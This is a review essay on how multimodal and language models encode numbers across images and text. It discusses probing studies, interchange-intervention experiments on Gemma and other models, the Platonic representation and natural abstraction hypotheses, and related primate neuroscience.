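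Fu, Li and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed to accuracy, on a scale where 1 means the factor explains all the variation that the other factors leave unexplained. The choice of model scored 0.325, the condition 0.005 and the kind of object 0.001. They attribute the effect of model choice to architecture, but the seven models also differ in size, image resolution and training data.

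They then trained linear probes to read the number at each layer. In all the models, the probes could read the number from the early layers of the vision encoder. In the later layers of the language model, the number remained readable in the stronger models but became harder to read towards the output in the weaker ones. Fu, Li and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how the language component turns its input into an answer, although they note that probes provide only correlational evidence.

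The early success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probes could be relying on total coloured area. They used only the images of coloured dots, and the dots are the same size at every number, so total area rises with number. In the first layer of a typical vision encoder, each patch vector is a weighted sum of pixel values. The average over all patches therefore reflects how much colour the image contains, and a probe could predict the number from that. Testing the same probes on images with fixed total area would be a better check. The fading near the output partly repeats what the scores already show, because the last layers prepare the answer, and the state just before a wrong answer will carry less information about the right one.

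Comparing InternVL3-1B with InternVL3-8B gives better evidence that the language component matters. They use the same kind of vision encoder with language models of very different sizes, and they scored 16 and 77 percent. Fu, Li and colleagues also gave each language component typed sentences such as "The number is 7" and examined how it spaced the numbers from 1 to 100. A logarithmic scale explained 93 to 95 percent of the variation along the main direction in the four stronger models, but only 17 percent in CLIP and 29 percent in LLaVA-1.5. It explained 84 percent in InternVL3-1B, which had the lowest counting score of all, so an orderly scale for typed numbers may help a model name quantities but is not enough.

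### The right number behind a wrong answer

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) showed four open models images of one to nine objects and examined each model's internal state just before it answered. They trained one probe to read the true number from this state and another to read the answer the model would give. The true number became readable at earlier layers than the answer, and the two probes relied largely on different directions.

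The different directions are weak evidence on their own, because even two probes trained on the same labels can find different directions if they start from different random values. But El-Shangiti and colleagues also pushed the state away from the direction for the model's own answer and towards the direction for the true number. This raised accuracy on all four sets of artificial images, while pushing in random directions lowered it. As in similar experiments on text models, the researchers had to supply the right answer, so the result shows only that later layers can use this direction.

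In their other method, which doesn't require knowing the right answer, the researchers used a probe to detect signs that the model was about to make a mistake, then prompted it to try again. This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points. At least some wrong answers therefore occur because the model fails to use information it already has.

### The hypothesis of separate number spaces

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) propose the fractured magnitude hypothesis to explain such failures. It holds that a model learns one scale of magnitude for images and another for text, with no common number space to connect them. For their main test, they trained a very small model from scratch, so they knew exactly which numbers it had seen in which form.

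The model first learned to count a given letter in strings of 361 characters, with up to 99 occurrences. It then learned to count black stones among white distractors on a Go board, which also has 361 positions, but these boards had at most 49 black stones. The crucial test uses boards with 50 to 99 black stones. The model can write these numbers and count that many letters, but its training never paired a number in this range with an image.

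The model counted perfectly up to 49 stones but got every board with 50 to 99 stones wrong. It still counted letters perfectly up to 99. Its wrong answers clustered on 49 and on small numbers such as 5 and 6, or were empty.

Pang and colleagues argue that the visual side still carried the right number. They trained a probe to detect whether a single position held a black stone, using only boards with up to 49. The sum of its detections matched the exact number of stones on boards with up to 120. The probe shows that the model's internal state records where each stone is, which is easy when every stone fills exactly one patch. But because the researchers did the adding, the result doesn't show that anything in the model represents 75.

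Their comparison test is more informative. The model learned to judge whether the number of stones on a board matched the number of letters in a string, again from examples with no more than 49 stones. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy began to decline around the middle of that range and fell to chance at 100 or more stones.

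This success is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. If the two scales had nothing in common, the model should not be able to match 75 stones with 75 letters without having been trained on that pairing. Some common measure must extend beyond the training range, though it may not be number. Since boards and strings both have 361 positions, the model could be comparing the fraction of positions filled. Strings of a different length would test whether it is.

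The direct evidence for separate mechanisms comes from attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions. Pang and colleagues removed heads one by one to find which ones each task needed. In 73.58 percent of cases, counting stones and counting letters needed entirely different heads. However, the language part of this small model has only four heads, so how to interpret that figure depends on how many each task needed. With heads chosen at random, the two tasks would have none in common 75 percent of the time if each needed one head, but only 17 percent of the time if each needed two. The tasks could also use different heads to collect the stones and the letters and still represent the two totals in the same way.

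### Separate codes or a failed link

If 75 stones and 75 letters produced exactly the same internal state just before the answer, the model would give the same answer for both. It doesn't, because it fails to name the number of stones. So above 49, this model doesn't have a single code in the strictest sense.

But the two codes could share most of their coordinates and differ only in a component that marks the input as an image. The output stage may then have learned that the answer to an image is never above 49. The wrong answers give some reason to suspect this. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, and in its training on boards, an answer that began with 5 or 6 always ended there. Some of the 5s and 6s may therefore be the correct first digits of numbers in the fifties and sixties. If the model usually answers 5 for boards with 50 to 59 stones, information about the quantity would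 have reached the output, and the error would have come from stopping after the first digit.

Other tests could separate the explanations more directly. Researchers could train a probe on strings with up to 99 letters and test it on boards with 50 to 99 stones, so that the model has to do the adding. They could also insert the state for 75 letters while the model processes a board, much as others have swapped states between typed and pictured sums. More simply, they could train the model on a few boards with 60 and 80 stones. If it could then name 70, it would already have had a usable scale and lacked only the link to the numerals.

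Pang and colleagues found a similar gap in a large model, Qwen3-VL-32B, using boards with 36 positions and up to 20 black stones. The model counted badly above five stones and almost never got 15 right, although probes could recover the number of stones with an average error below 0.1. This test differs because the model's training very probably included many pictures of six to 20 things paired with the right numeral, so a lack of such pairs is unlikely to explain the gap. The result fits a failed link between seen quantities and numerals at least as well as it fits separate codes for them.

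They conclude that more data will not be enough and that models need a design or training method that enforces a common number space. The best models' scores are only partial evidence against this. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right on all 50 arrays of up to 60 dots, but it may have listed the dots in its hidden reasoning, which would have made a common number space unnecessary.

### Whether language changes the visual code

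Some psychologists think number words sharpen people's perception of quantity, and training with text might do the same for a vision encoder. In *Does Language Stabilize Quantity Representations in Vision Transformers?*, Rivière, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared four vision transformers trained only to classify images with five CLIP models trained on images and their captions. They used pairs of images with up to 32 rectangles or 7 to 28 dots, and measured how similar each model's vectors for the two images were.

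In both kinds of model, images with the same number of items had more similar vectors than images with different numbers, especially in later layers. The average difference in similarity was about 0.016, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. It was 0.006 larger in the models trained with captions, which is statistically significant but very small.

The caption models had also learned from about two billion images, compared with 14 million for the vision-only models. More data might have made them more sensitive to everything, but Rivière and colleagues found no extra sensitivity to total area. With rectangles, the vision-only models were more sensitive. This makes the amount of data a less likely explanation, though the two sets of images also differed in content. The vision-only models also had some input from language, since they learned from category labels that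 people had assigned.

*Probing Representations of Numbers in Vision and Language Models* (2022) found that language contributed strongly to how vision-and-language models arrange numbers. A model that learns from images and text together may therefore have a common code for numbers partly because the text shaped how it represents both.

None of these studies tested whether an image model and a text model trained completely separately represent number similarly. That comparison would test the Platonic representation hypothesis much more directly, because neither model could have learned its representation of number from the other. Researchers could look for a rotation that maps the image model's states for sets of objects onto the text model's states for numerals, then run the usual checks on held-out numbers and on confounding quantities such as area.

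### Singular and plural nouns

Grammatical number is much coarser than cardinal number, the exact count of things. English grammar distinguishes only one from more than one, so two apples and two hundred apples take the same plural. Singular and plural are still a good way to test whether information from images and from text reaches the same mechanism.

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught two small versions of Qwen3-VL pairs of invented nouns, one singular and one plural. Each noun was a new embedding with random starting values, so no spelling could reveal which was which, and training changed only these embeddings. In one condition, the model received pictures of one or several imaginary creatures, with captions identical apart from the noun. In the other, it received sentences without pictures, in which the verb or another word showed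 whether the noun was singular or plural.

After either kind of training, the models preferred the correct verb form in new sentences more often than chance, though less often than with real nouns. The embeddings of the new singular and plural nouns had moved towards those of real nouns of the same number. In the smaller model, they moved further when it learned the nouns from pictures.

Studdiford and Misra used four methods to locate the parts of the model that control verb agreement for real nouns, and then taught the model new nouns. Interventions on these parts also changed the verb for the new nouns. The effect didn't differ significantly between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text (p = 0.65). Although this is a null result, together with the model's correct verb choices it is good evidence that information from images can enter the same grammatical mechanism as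 information from text.

The design also made this outcome more likely, because the rest of the model was frozen and training could succeed only by moving the new embeddings to places that the model already treated as singular or plural. The experiment shows that the link between plural words and pictures of several things extends to new words, but the model probably learned that link from captioned pictures, such as images of several dogs paired with the word "dogs". A language such as Slovene, which has a separate form for exactly two things, would allow a slightly finer test, with pictures of two creatures and of three.

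## Interventions that swap one number for another inside a multimodal model

The interventions on nouns tested only the difference between one and more than one. To find out whether a model has a common code for 52 in text and images, researchers have to replace another number with 52 inside the model and check whether the answer changes to match in both cases.

Probes and RSA cannot replace these interventions, because a model's later layers may ignore information that a probe can decode. For this reason, *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) describes shifting a model's state along chosen directions and measuring how its predictions change.

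*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) found that RSA can understate or overstate how well representations transfer between networks. Grant trained small networks to read a series of 1 to 20 items and then produce the same number of responses. Two recurrent networks with different random starting weights got a low RSA score for their input embeddings, although Grant could transfer embeddings between them without disrupting their behaviour. The low score was partly due to the type of correlation used. A recurrent network and a transformer got a higher RSA score for their later states, but transfers between those states had little success. The transformer recounts the items at every step instead of keeping a running total, so it has no stored total to replace.

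### How a swap works

An interchange intervention copies part of the model's internal state from one input, the donor, into its run on another, the base. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early study of this kind, swapped representations at particular places in a language model. But a number may be spread over thousands of units that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore describes a method that learns which directions to swap. The swap itself is

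h′ = h + R(Rᵀh_donor − Rᵀh)

Here h is the base state, and the columns of R are the chosen directions, which are perpendicular to each other and have length one. Rᵀh lists the base state's positions along these directions. The bracket is the donor's positions minus the base's, and R converts that difference into a change in the full state. The new state h′ has the donor's positions along the chosen directions and keeps the base's positions along every direction perpendicular to them.

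Suppose a state has two components and the number lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The base state (5, 0) is at position 3 along this direction, and the donor state (0, 10) is at position 8. The difference is 5, so the swap adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the base state and gives (8, 4), which is at position 8. The swap doesn't change the base state's position along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), which is −4, while the donor's is 6. Copying only the donor's first component would have put the number at 0, and copying only the second would have put it at 11.

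The researcher finds R by starting with random directions and adjusting them until the model, with its weights frozen, tends to give the donor's answer after a swap. The researcher then tests R on new pairs of inputs. Because the search accepts any directions that produce the right output, it may pick up activity that the model doesn't normally use to produce that output. Grant points out that the method isn't guaranteed to avoid this.

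### Two routes to 52

Juan and colleagues used this method on the multimodal model Gemma4-12B-it, with addition and subtraction problems whose answers lay between 0 and 99. They presented each operation both as text and as an image, giving four conditions. For example, 17 + 35 as text and 91 − 39 as an image both have the answer 52. The text accompanying each image said only to output a number. The researchers turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning so it couldn't work through the problem in words first, and they used only problems that it got right.

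The swap took place at layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer. By then the model has processed the whole input, and this position has the same role for text and images.

If the base is 17 + 14 and the donor is 17 + 35, both typed, a successful swap makes the model output 52 even though its input is still 17 + 14. With 22 directions, swaps produced the donor's complete answer 83 percent of the time for typed addition, 86 percent for typed subtraction, 75 percent for pictured addition and 69 percent for pictured subtraction. Juan and colleagues chose 22 because it was the smallest number they tried that kept at least 90 percent of the success rate of 32 directions in every condition.

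Each condition therefore has a small set of directions that largely control the answer. To test whether these sets match, the researchers used the directions learned in one condition to swap answers in another. They scored the result on a scale where 0 percent is the success of 22 random directions along which the state varies and 100 percent is the success of the condition's own directions. They then tried to map one set onto the other with a rotation and a single change of scale.

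| Learned from | Tested on | Direct reuse | Rotation and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed addition | Pictured addition | 30% | 79% |
| Typed subtraction | Pictured subtraction | 53% | 98% |
| Pictured addition | Typed addition | 60% | 95% |
| Pictured subtraction | Typed subtraction | 69% | 93% |
| Average | | 53.2% | 91.4% |

Typed 17 + 35 and pictured 91 − 39 differ in both modality and operation. In such cases, direct reuse recovered about 38 percent of the effect on average, compared with 77 percent when only the operation changed. With a rotation and rescaling, recovery from typed addition to pictured subtraction was 84 percent. Chaining two simpler maps, one that changed the modality and one that changed the operation, recovered almost as much.

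Juan and colleagues conclude that text and images share a geometry but not coordinates. It would be more exact to say that the coordinates partly overlap, because direct reuse did far better than random directions. Some overlap is expected, since all four conditions end with the model choosing among the same ten digits.

The last two columns of the table differ by more than a rotation. In direct reuse, the researchers used directions learned from typed sums to swap answers between two pictured sums. In the other test, they took the change in state between two typed sums, such as 17 + 14 and 17 + 35, translated it, and added it to the state for a pictured sum along directions learned from pictures. Some of the improvement may come from using the directions learned from pictures. But this test is also more demanding in one way, because the change comes entirely from text.

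Rescaling without a rotation recovered only 0.6 percent, but this is almost no evidence that the directions differ. The axes within each learned set are arbitrary, so the first axis for text need not match the first axis for images. Copying coordinates from one set to the other would therefore fail even if text and images used the same 22-dimensional space. The evidence that the directions differ is that direct reuse failed.

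The good fit after rotation is much more informative. A rotation in 22 dimensions has 231 adjustable parameters, while the average states for 100 answers have 2,200 coordinates, so a rotation cannot match arbitrary codes. The fitted rotation also worked on sums left out of the fit, and an unrestricted linear map did only slightly better, at 96.3 percent. Rotation without rescaling recovered 71.8 percent, because the same change of number moves the state a shorter distance for images than for text. The fitted scale was about 0.65 from text to images and 1.28 in the other direction. The two scales would be exact inverses if the match were perfect, but least-squares fitting shrinks both when the match is imperfect. After correction for this shrinkage, changes in the image conditions are about 0.7 times as long as those in text.

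Fourier features, the circles that other researchers found in text models, account for only a minor part of the effect of swapping Gemma's 22 directions. Juan and colleagues ranked the directions by how closely they aligned with Fourier features and swapped only the top 11, which recovered about 23 percent of the full effect in Gemma and 84 percent in Llama 3.1-8B. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Llama's full set had only 16 directions, so 11 was a larger share. But pushing the state directly along Fourier directions gave the same contrast, making the intended number the top prediction 52 percent of the time in Llama and about 5 percent in Gemma. Swapping only the remaining 11 directions in Gemma recovered just 7 percent of the effect, so most of it required both halves together.

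### Whether the shared code is only the next digit

Juan and colleagues intervened at the position where the model is about to write the first digit of its answer. Typed 17 + 35 and pictured 91 − 39 both equal 52, so that digit is 5 in each case. The states could therefore be alike because the model is preparing to write 5, even if it has no common code for 52.

To test this, the researchers separated the directions that the output layer uses to choose a digit from those it doesn't. The output layer has one vector for each digit, and the choice between two digits depends on the difference between their vectors. Ten vectors have nine independent differences, so the researchers divided the 22 directions into nine readout directions, which affect the choice directly, and 13 hidden directions, which can affect it only if later layers convert them first.

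The readout directions are essential for an immediate effect. Removing the digit differences from the swap reduced its success rate from between 70 and 87 percent to below 1 percent, while removing nine random directions left it between 34 and 79 percent.

The hidden directions still carried the number. Juan and colleagues fitted a rotation between conditions on 80 of the 100 possible answers and used it to identify the other 20. They chose correctly among the 20 in 75.5 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for guessing. However, 13 random directions outside the readout reached 38.3 percent, so number information is widespread in the model's state but more concentrated in the learned directions.

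Relations between neighbouring numbers also carried over. Using all 22 directions, the researchers fitted a rotation that moved the state for each number in typed addition towards the state for the next one. When they applied it to numbers left out of the fit, the rotated state was closest to that of the correct next number in 65 to 70 percent of cases in all four conditions. But the rotation describes how the states are arranged better than it describes how the model adds one, because the model wrote the next number only 9.5 percent of the time when the researchers used the rotation to change its state.

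Swapping only the hidden directions produced the donor's full answer in just 3 to 6 percent of cases. Juan and colleagues suspected that the model still uses the number these directions carry, but one step later, when it writes the second digit. They tested this by mixing two donors.

Suppose the base is again 17 + 14. The researchers take the readout directions from a sum whose answer is 52 and the hidden directions from one whose answer is 57, so both donors' answers start with 5. For pairs like this, the probability of the shared first digit was 0.965, compared with 0.963 when everything came from the first donor. The second digit, however, matched the answer of the donor that supplied the hidden directions.

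| Readout directions from | Hidden directions from | Model writes 52 | Model writes 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 79.9% | not reported |
| 52 | 57 | 3.7% | 69.2% |
| 52 | an unrelated number | not reported | 8.9% |

The figures are averages over many pairs with the same first digit. In separate trials, the researchers supplied the first digit themselves, so the model continued from the same text in every case. The model's top prediction was then the second digit of the hidden number 77.6 percent of the time. The researchers changed nothing else at this step, so the effect must have come from the model's attention to the state they had edited earlier.

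This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the shared code contains only the next digit, but the code could still represent the whole answer as a string of digits. When the two donors were 52 and 67, the model wrote 57 in 51.6 percent of cases, taking the first digit from 52 and the second from 67. A single code for quantity would not naturally produce this mixture, but a plan to write "5" and then "7" would. Such a plan could also explain how the researchers identified numbers left out of the fit, since each of those numbers combines digits that occur in others.

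Juan and colleagues also gave the model prompts that require no arithmetic, such as "Repeat this number: 43". The hidden directions arranged the numbers much as they did for arithmetic prompts. After a fitted rotation, matching these states to arithmetic ones identified the right number somewhat more often than matching arithmetic states to each other, though agreement measured by RSA was lower. The shared state is therefore not specific to calculation, and the researchers cautiously call it a latent numerical result state. Tasks in which the model uses the number without writing it would help show whether the state represents a quantity or the digits the model is about to write. For example, if the model is asked whether 17 + 14 is more than 40, putting 52 into its state should change the answer from no to yes.

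A second model, Ministral-3-14B, gave similar but weaker results. Swaps of 32 directions produced the complete donor answer only 30 to 40 percent of the time. Replacing only the hidden part raised the model's chance of choosing the new second digit from 5 to 39 percent and hardly affected the first digit. The replication did not compare direct reuse with a fitted rotation, so the evidence that a rotation transfers control of the answer comes only from Gemma.

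### From printed sums to sets of objects

The images contained printed digits rather than things to count, so Gemma might recognise the characters in a picture of 17 + 35, turn them into states much like those for typed text, and add them with the same mechanism.

The same network also processes both kinds of input and was trained on text and images, so its two codes did not develop independently. Their agreement could come from training that rewarded the same answer for both. The tests also use only integers from 0 to 99, so the model never writes more than two digits, and the main comparisons cover only addition and subtraction. In preliminary tests, multiplication depended on several intermediate results whose directions changed from layer to layer.

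The researchers also fitted the rotation, so its success shows that someone who knows how the codes correspond can translate between them, but not that the model does so. Grant gives a reason to be careful with fitted maps in general. A one-way map from one counting network to another worked almost perfectly with two dimensions, while a stricter method, which required swaps to work within each network and in both directions between them, needed about four. The one-way map could succeed partly by using activity that had no effect in the original network. Juan and colleagues' rotation is more constrained than the one-way map, and they tested it in both directions.

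The missing experiment is the same swap between dot arrays and numerals. Researchers would first learn directions separately for each format and check that swaps work within it, for example by making a model output "three" when given five dots. If swaps fail within a format, a failure between formats would be uninterpretable. Researchers would then put the state for the numeral 3 into a run with five dots, and the state for three dots into a run with the numeral 5. They would try each swap both directly and after a rotation fitted to other numbers.

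Some tasks should require the model to use the number, not just name it. If the model has to add two to the number of dots in an image of five, replacing the 5 with a 3 inside the model should change its answer from 7 to 5. Another task could be to judge whether there are more than four dots. The area and density of the dots would have to vary independently of their number.

| Result | Interpretation |
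|---|---|
| Direct swaps work both ways, in naming, adding and comparing | One code for dots and numerals at that stage of the model |
| Swaps work only after a rotation fitted to other numbers | Shared geometry in different coordinates |
| Swaps change the number written but not sums or comparisons | A shared output stage |
| A swap from 52 gives answers such as 48 or 55 | A shared approximate scale, without a shared exact number |
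| Swaps work within each format but not between them | Probably separate codes, unless the link is at another stage |

The experiment is harder than the one with printed sums because many open models miscount even small sets. If only the numbers from one to seven are usable, two simple ordered scales could match well after a rotation. A comparison task would allow larger sets, since the model wouldn't have to name their exact number. The researchers would also have to find where to intervene. A numeral can occupy one position in the input, while information about 30 dots is spread across many image patches and may come together only near the answer, where the model is already preparing its output.

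In principle, Grant's method also allows swaps between an image network and a separately trained text model, since it learns a rotation for each network and then exchanges the aligned parts. But Grant's results suggest that two networks may not encode numbers the same way. Some of the networks learned to repeat the number of items, some to give the remainder after dividing it by four, and others to round it to a multiple of three. Grant could swap the number within each network, but the codes transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks, even though the networks had the same design.

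### Silencing number areas in monkeys and people

Researchers can silence an area of an animal's brain with a drug, but they have not swapped one number for another in this way. Silencing is more like deleting part of a model's state than replacing it. It can show that the area is necessary for a task, but not that its cells represent the number the animal reports.

The clearest effect on number comes from monkeys that counted their own movements. Tanji, Sawamura and Shima (2002) reported in *Numerical representation for action in the parietal cortex of the monkey* that some parietal cells responded to the number of movements. The same group later silenced that region, area 5. DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017) report in *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* that the monkeys became worse at producing the right number of movements but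 not at a control task with the same movements.

DeWind and colleagues ran the study on red dots and red colour that Goffart cites against number neurons. The result was slightly less negative than accuracy alone would indicate. Silencing the ventral intraparietal area on one side of the brain left accuracy unchanged but slowed responses to displays on the opposite side, about equally in the number and colour tasks. Silencing the neighbouring lateral area lowered accuracy for those displays from 86 to 81 percent late in the sessions, with a slightly larger drop for colour judgements than for number judgements. DeWind and colleagues think the lateral area may support attention or decisions in general, or comparisons along any ordered scale.

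The number task also didn't test number alone. Both displays always had the same total number of dots, so the one with more red dots also had the higher proportion of red, and a monkey could have chosen the display that was mostly red. The other side of the brain was also still working. *Deficits in decision making* reports that the effects of silencing the lateral area in four monkeys faded while the area was still silenced, which suggests that other areas can compensate.

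The closest causal evidence for dots and numerals comes from people. *rTMS over intraparietal sulcus disrupts numerosity processing* (2007) reports that repeated magnetic pulses over the left intraparietal sulcus impaired comparisons of both dots and numerals, while pulses over the right improved them. A common code would explain this result, but so would two separate codes in the same region or a shared process for comparing things. DeWind and colleagues mention studies in which similar stimulation also affected judgements of line length.

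Recordings from monkeys have come closer to showing a code shared by dots and numerals. In *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026) trained two monkeys to respond to one to five dots, or to the corresponding numeral, with the same number of hand movements. They recorded from 247 cells in the ventral intraparietal area. Using activity from the period when the monkeys were preparing to move, a decoder trained on dot trials identified the number on numeral trials 60 percent of the time, and one trained on numeral trials was correct on 58 percent of dot trials (chance was 20 percent). This transfer is much stronger than any found in human recordings of dots and numerals.

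But the monkeys were about to make three movements whether they had seen three dots or a 3, just as Gemma is about to write the same digits whether the sum was typed or pictured. The cells may have encoded the planned movements more than the number seen. Consistent with this, 85 cells were selective for number regardless of format during planning, but only 21 were while the dots or numeral were on the screen. If the monkeys learned only after the delay whether to make movements or choose a matching display, they could not prepare a specific response during it. A decoder that still transferred between dots and numerals during the delay would be better evidence of a common number code. Researchers could then test whether the monkeys use that code by identifying cells in dot trials and stimulating them in numeral trials.

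Grant proposes a way to use swaps when researchers can record from a brain but not control it. They could map recorded activity into an artificial network and check whether the network produces the corresponding number. They would also train the mapping to produce brain states like those already recorded for that number, so that it might work from network to brain as well. Grant simulated this with two artificial networks, treating one as if it could only be recorded, and swaps into that network worked better with this method than with the alternatives tested. Confirming that swaps into a real brain work would still require stimulating it.

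## Theories of why separate systems might arrive at the same number code

Gemma processes typed and pictured sums in one network, so its two number codes may match only because the same training shaped both. Some theories predict that systems will arrive at matching codes even if they learn separately. These theories differ on whether the cause is the world all the systems learn about, the fact that small numbers occur more often than large ones, or the way people use numbers in text.

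### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that pictures and text are different records of the same events. A network has to model those events to predict either kind of record well. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text should therefore become more alike as they improve.

The argument for convergence has three premises, about tasks, network size and simplicity. The first is that each additional task rules out some possible representations. A network that only has to pick the larger of two numbers can use any code that keeps them in order. If it also has to add them, the code must also preserve how far apart they are, and if it has to classify them as odd or even, the code must clearly separate each number from its neighbours.

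Size matters because two small networks may be unable to form the best representation and may learn different substitutes, while larger networks are more likely to be able to form it. However, a larger network can also solve the same task in more ways, so the argument holds only if training favours simple solutions, and favours them more strongly in larger networks.

These premises limit what a network computes more than how it computes it. In Grant's counting experiments, a recurrent network kept a running total, while a transformer doing the same task recounted the items at every step. The simplest solution may differ between architectures.

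Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world, which consists of separate events. Each modality records every event in exactly one way and never records two different events alike. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, the dot product of the two observations' vectors approaches their pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant:

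PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose "three" and "four" each appear in 1 percent of passages. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in one passage in 10,000. If they actually appear together in one in 1,000, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is ln 10, about 2.3.

In the idealized world, pictures of two events occur together exactly as often as descriptions of them. The PMI values are therefore the same in both modalities, and so are the dot products, apart from the constant. Dot products determine how vectors are arranged relative to one another but not which way the whole arrangement points. So even in the ideal case, the argument predicts that the two systems will share a geometry, but it doesn't predict that they will share coordinates.

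*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* objects that the one-to-one assumption makes the statistics of all modalities identical from the start. For number, the assumption is false. A photograph of three apples shows their size and colour, which the words "three apples" leave out. The word "three" may also refer to three o'clock or three ideas, which a photograph cannot show as a set of three things. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that representations can match only to the extent that the inputs share information.

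Their study of colour shows that a match is possible in practice. They worked out one layout of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs and another from language models trained on text. Both roughly matched the differences that people perceive. For colour, as for number, we know the correct arrangement in advance.

### Tests with pictures and captions

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair, Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and measured how many of the ten matched. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match and chance is about 0.01.

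Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks inflate certain measures, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the images and captions and measured how high the scores could get by chance. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

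However, this comparison changed two things at once, because CKA both covers the whole arrangement and depends on distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and checked which links two models shared. Across 204 pairs of models, this agreement generally rose with model capability, so the convergence isn't only local.

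When shared neighbours also had to lie at similar distances, the score fell to 39 percent of its original value under a fairly loose criterion, and to 6 percent under one that gives almost no credit to distances that differ by 5 percent. Mismatches averaging 15 to 20 percent, many of them smaller, would produce roughly these figures, so the distances could still be related. More importantly, the score's rise with capability also weakened as the criterion became stricter.

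If numbers lie along a line, the minimum spanning tree connects each number to the next, whatever the spacing, so an evenly spaced line and a logarithmic one would have the same tree. If You and colleagues are right about what converges, separate systems should share the order of numbers but not necessarily their spacing.

The agreement is also coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model. The overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, while pairs of models in the same modality stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When they compared the nearest 1 percent of items instead, the overlap between vision and language remained stable. The two models can both group pictures of cars together but differ on which cars are most similar. For numbers, the equivalent would be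 two models that both represent 52 as fairly large but don't both place it between 51 and 53.

Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, those that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer matched vision models more closely. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, partly restored the trend by using better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were cut to a tenth of their length, so clear content seems to matter more than length.

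*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly argues that a representation depends on a model's input data as well as the model itself. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, though, longer captions stopped helping at 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models.

Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation between agreement with vision and performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. This is only weak evidence against a shared number code, because they measured agreement about whole scenes and didn't isolate number.

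A more pessimistic view is that larger models will never close the gap. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the similarities between pairs of images differed from those between their captions about three times as much as the similarities from two models of the same modality differed from each other. But those two models were larger and smaller versions of one design. Two vision models with different training differed more than three times as much as vision and text did. The measure therefore seems to reflect how a model was trained at least as much as its modality.

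On analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK," text models ranked the right answer among their top ten more than 75 percent of the time, and vision models did so less than 45 percent of the time. This doesn't tell us much about small sets of objects, which a picture shows completely, because a country is hard to photograph.

Similarity can also come from the architecture. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, which fell to 0.612 after training. A high score alone is therefore not evidence that models learned the same thing.

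The results for mathematics were more favorable to the hypothesis. The models were more alike on easy problems than on hard ones (0.89 versus 0.76), whereas in science and on questions about common misconceptions they were more alike on the hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, which fits the premise that demanding tasks leave fewer options. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it.

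### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts systems learn. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the introduction to his research project, divides it into three claims. The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information relevant far from the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that many different kinds of mind or machine learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

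The number of apples in a crate is a plausible example. Someone who orders the crate from another city needs to know how many apples it contains but not where each one is. The hypothesis predicts that different learners will have a concept of number. Unlike the Platonic hypothesis, it doesn't require them to agree on the distances between numbers.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that such concepts can be translated under certain conditions between two ideal learners that make the same predictions about the same data but may explain it with different hidden variables. Under these conditions, one learner's variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's. Roughly, the variable must account for everything that different parts of the data have in common, and each part alone must be enough to recover it. They also show that approximate versions of the conditions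 are enough.

Suppose the parts are a photograph of the apples and a label on the crate that gives their number. The number of apples meets both conditions, because it is all that the photograph and the label have in common and either one reveals it. If the parts are instead the individual apples, the number doesn't meet both conditions, because no single apple reveals how many there are. A network trained only on single photographs may therefore be less likely to represent number than one also trained on labels.

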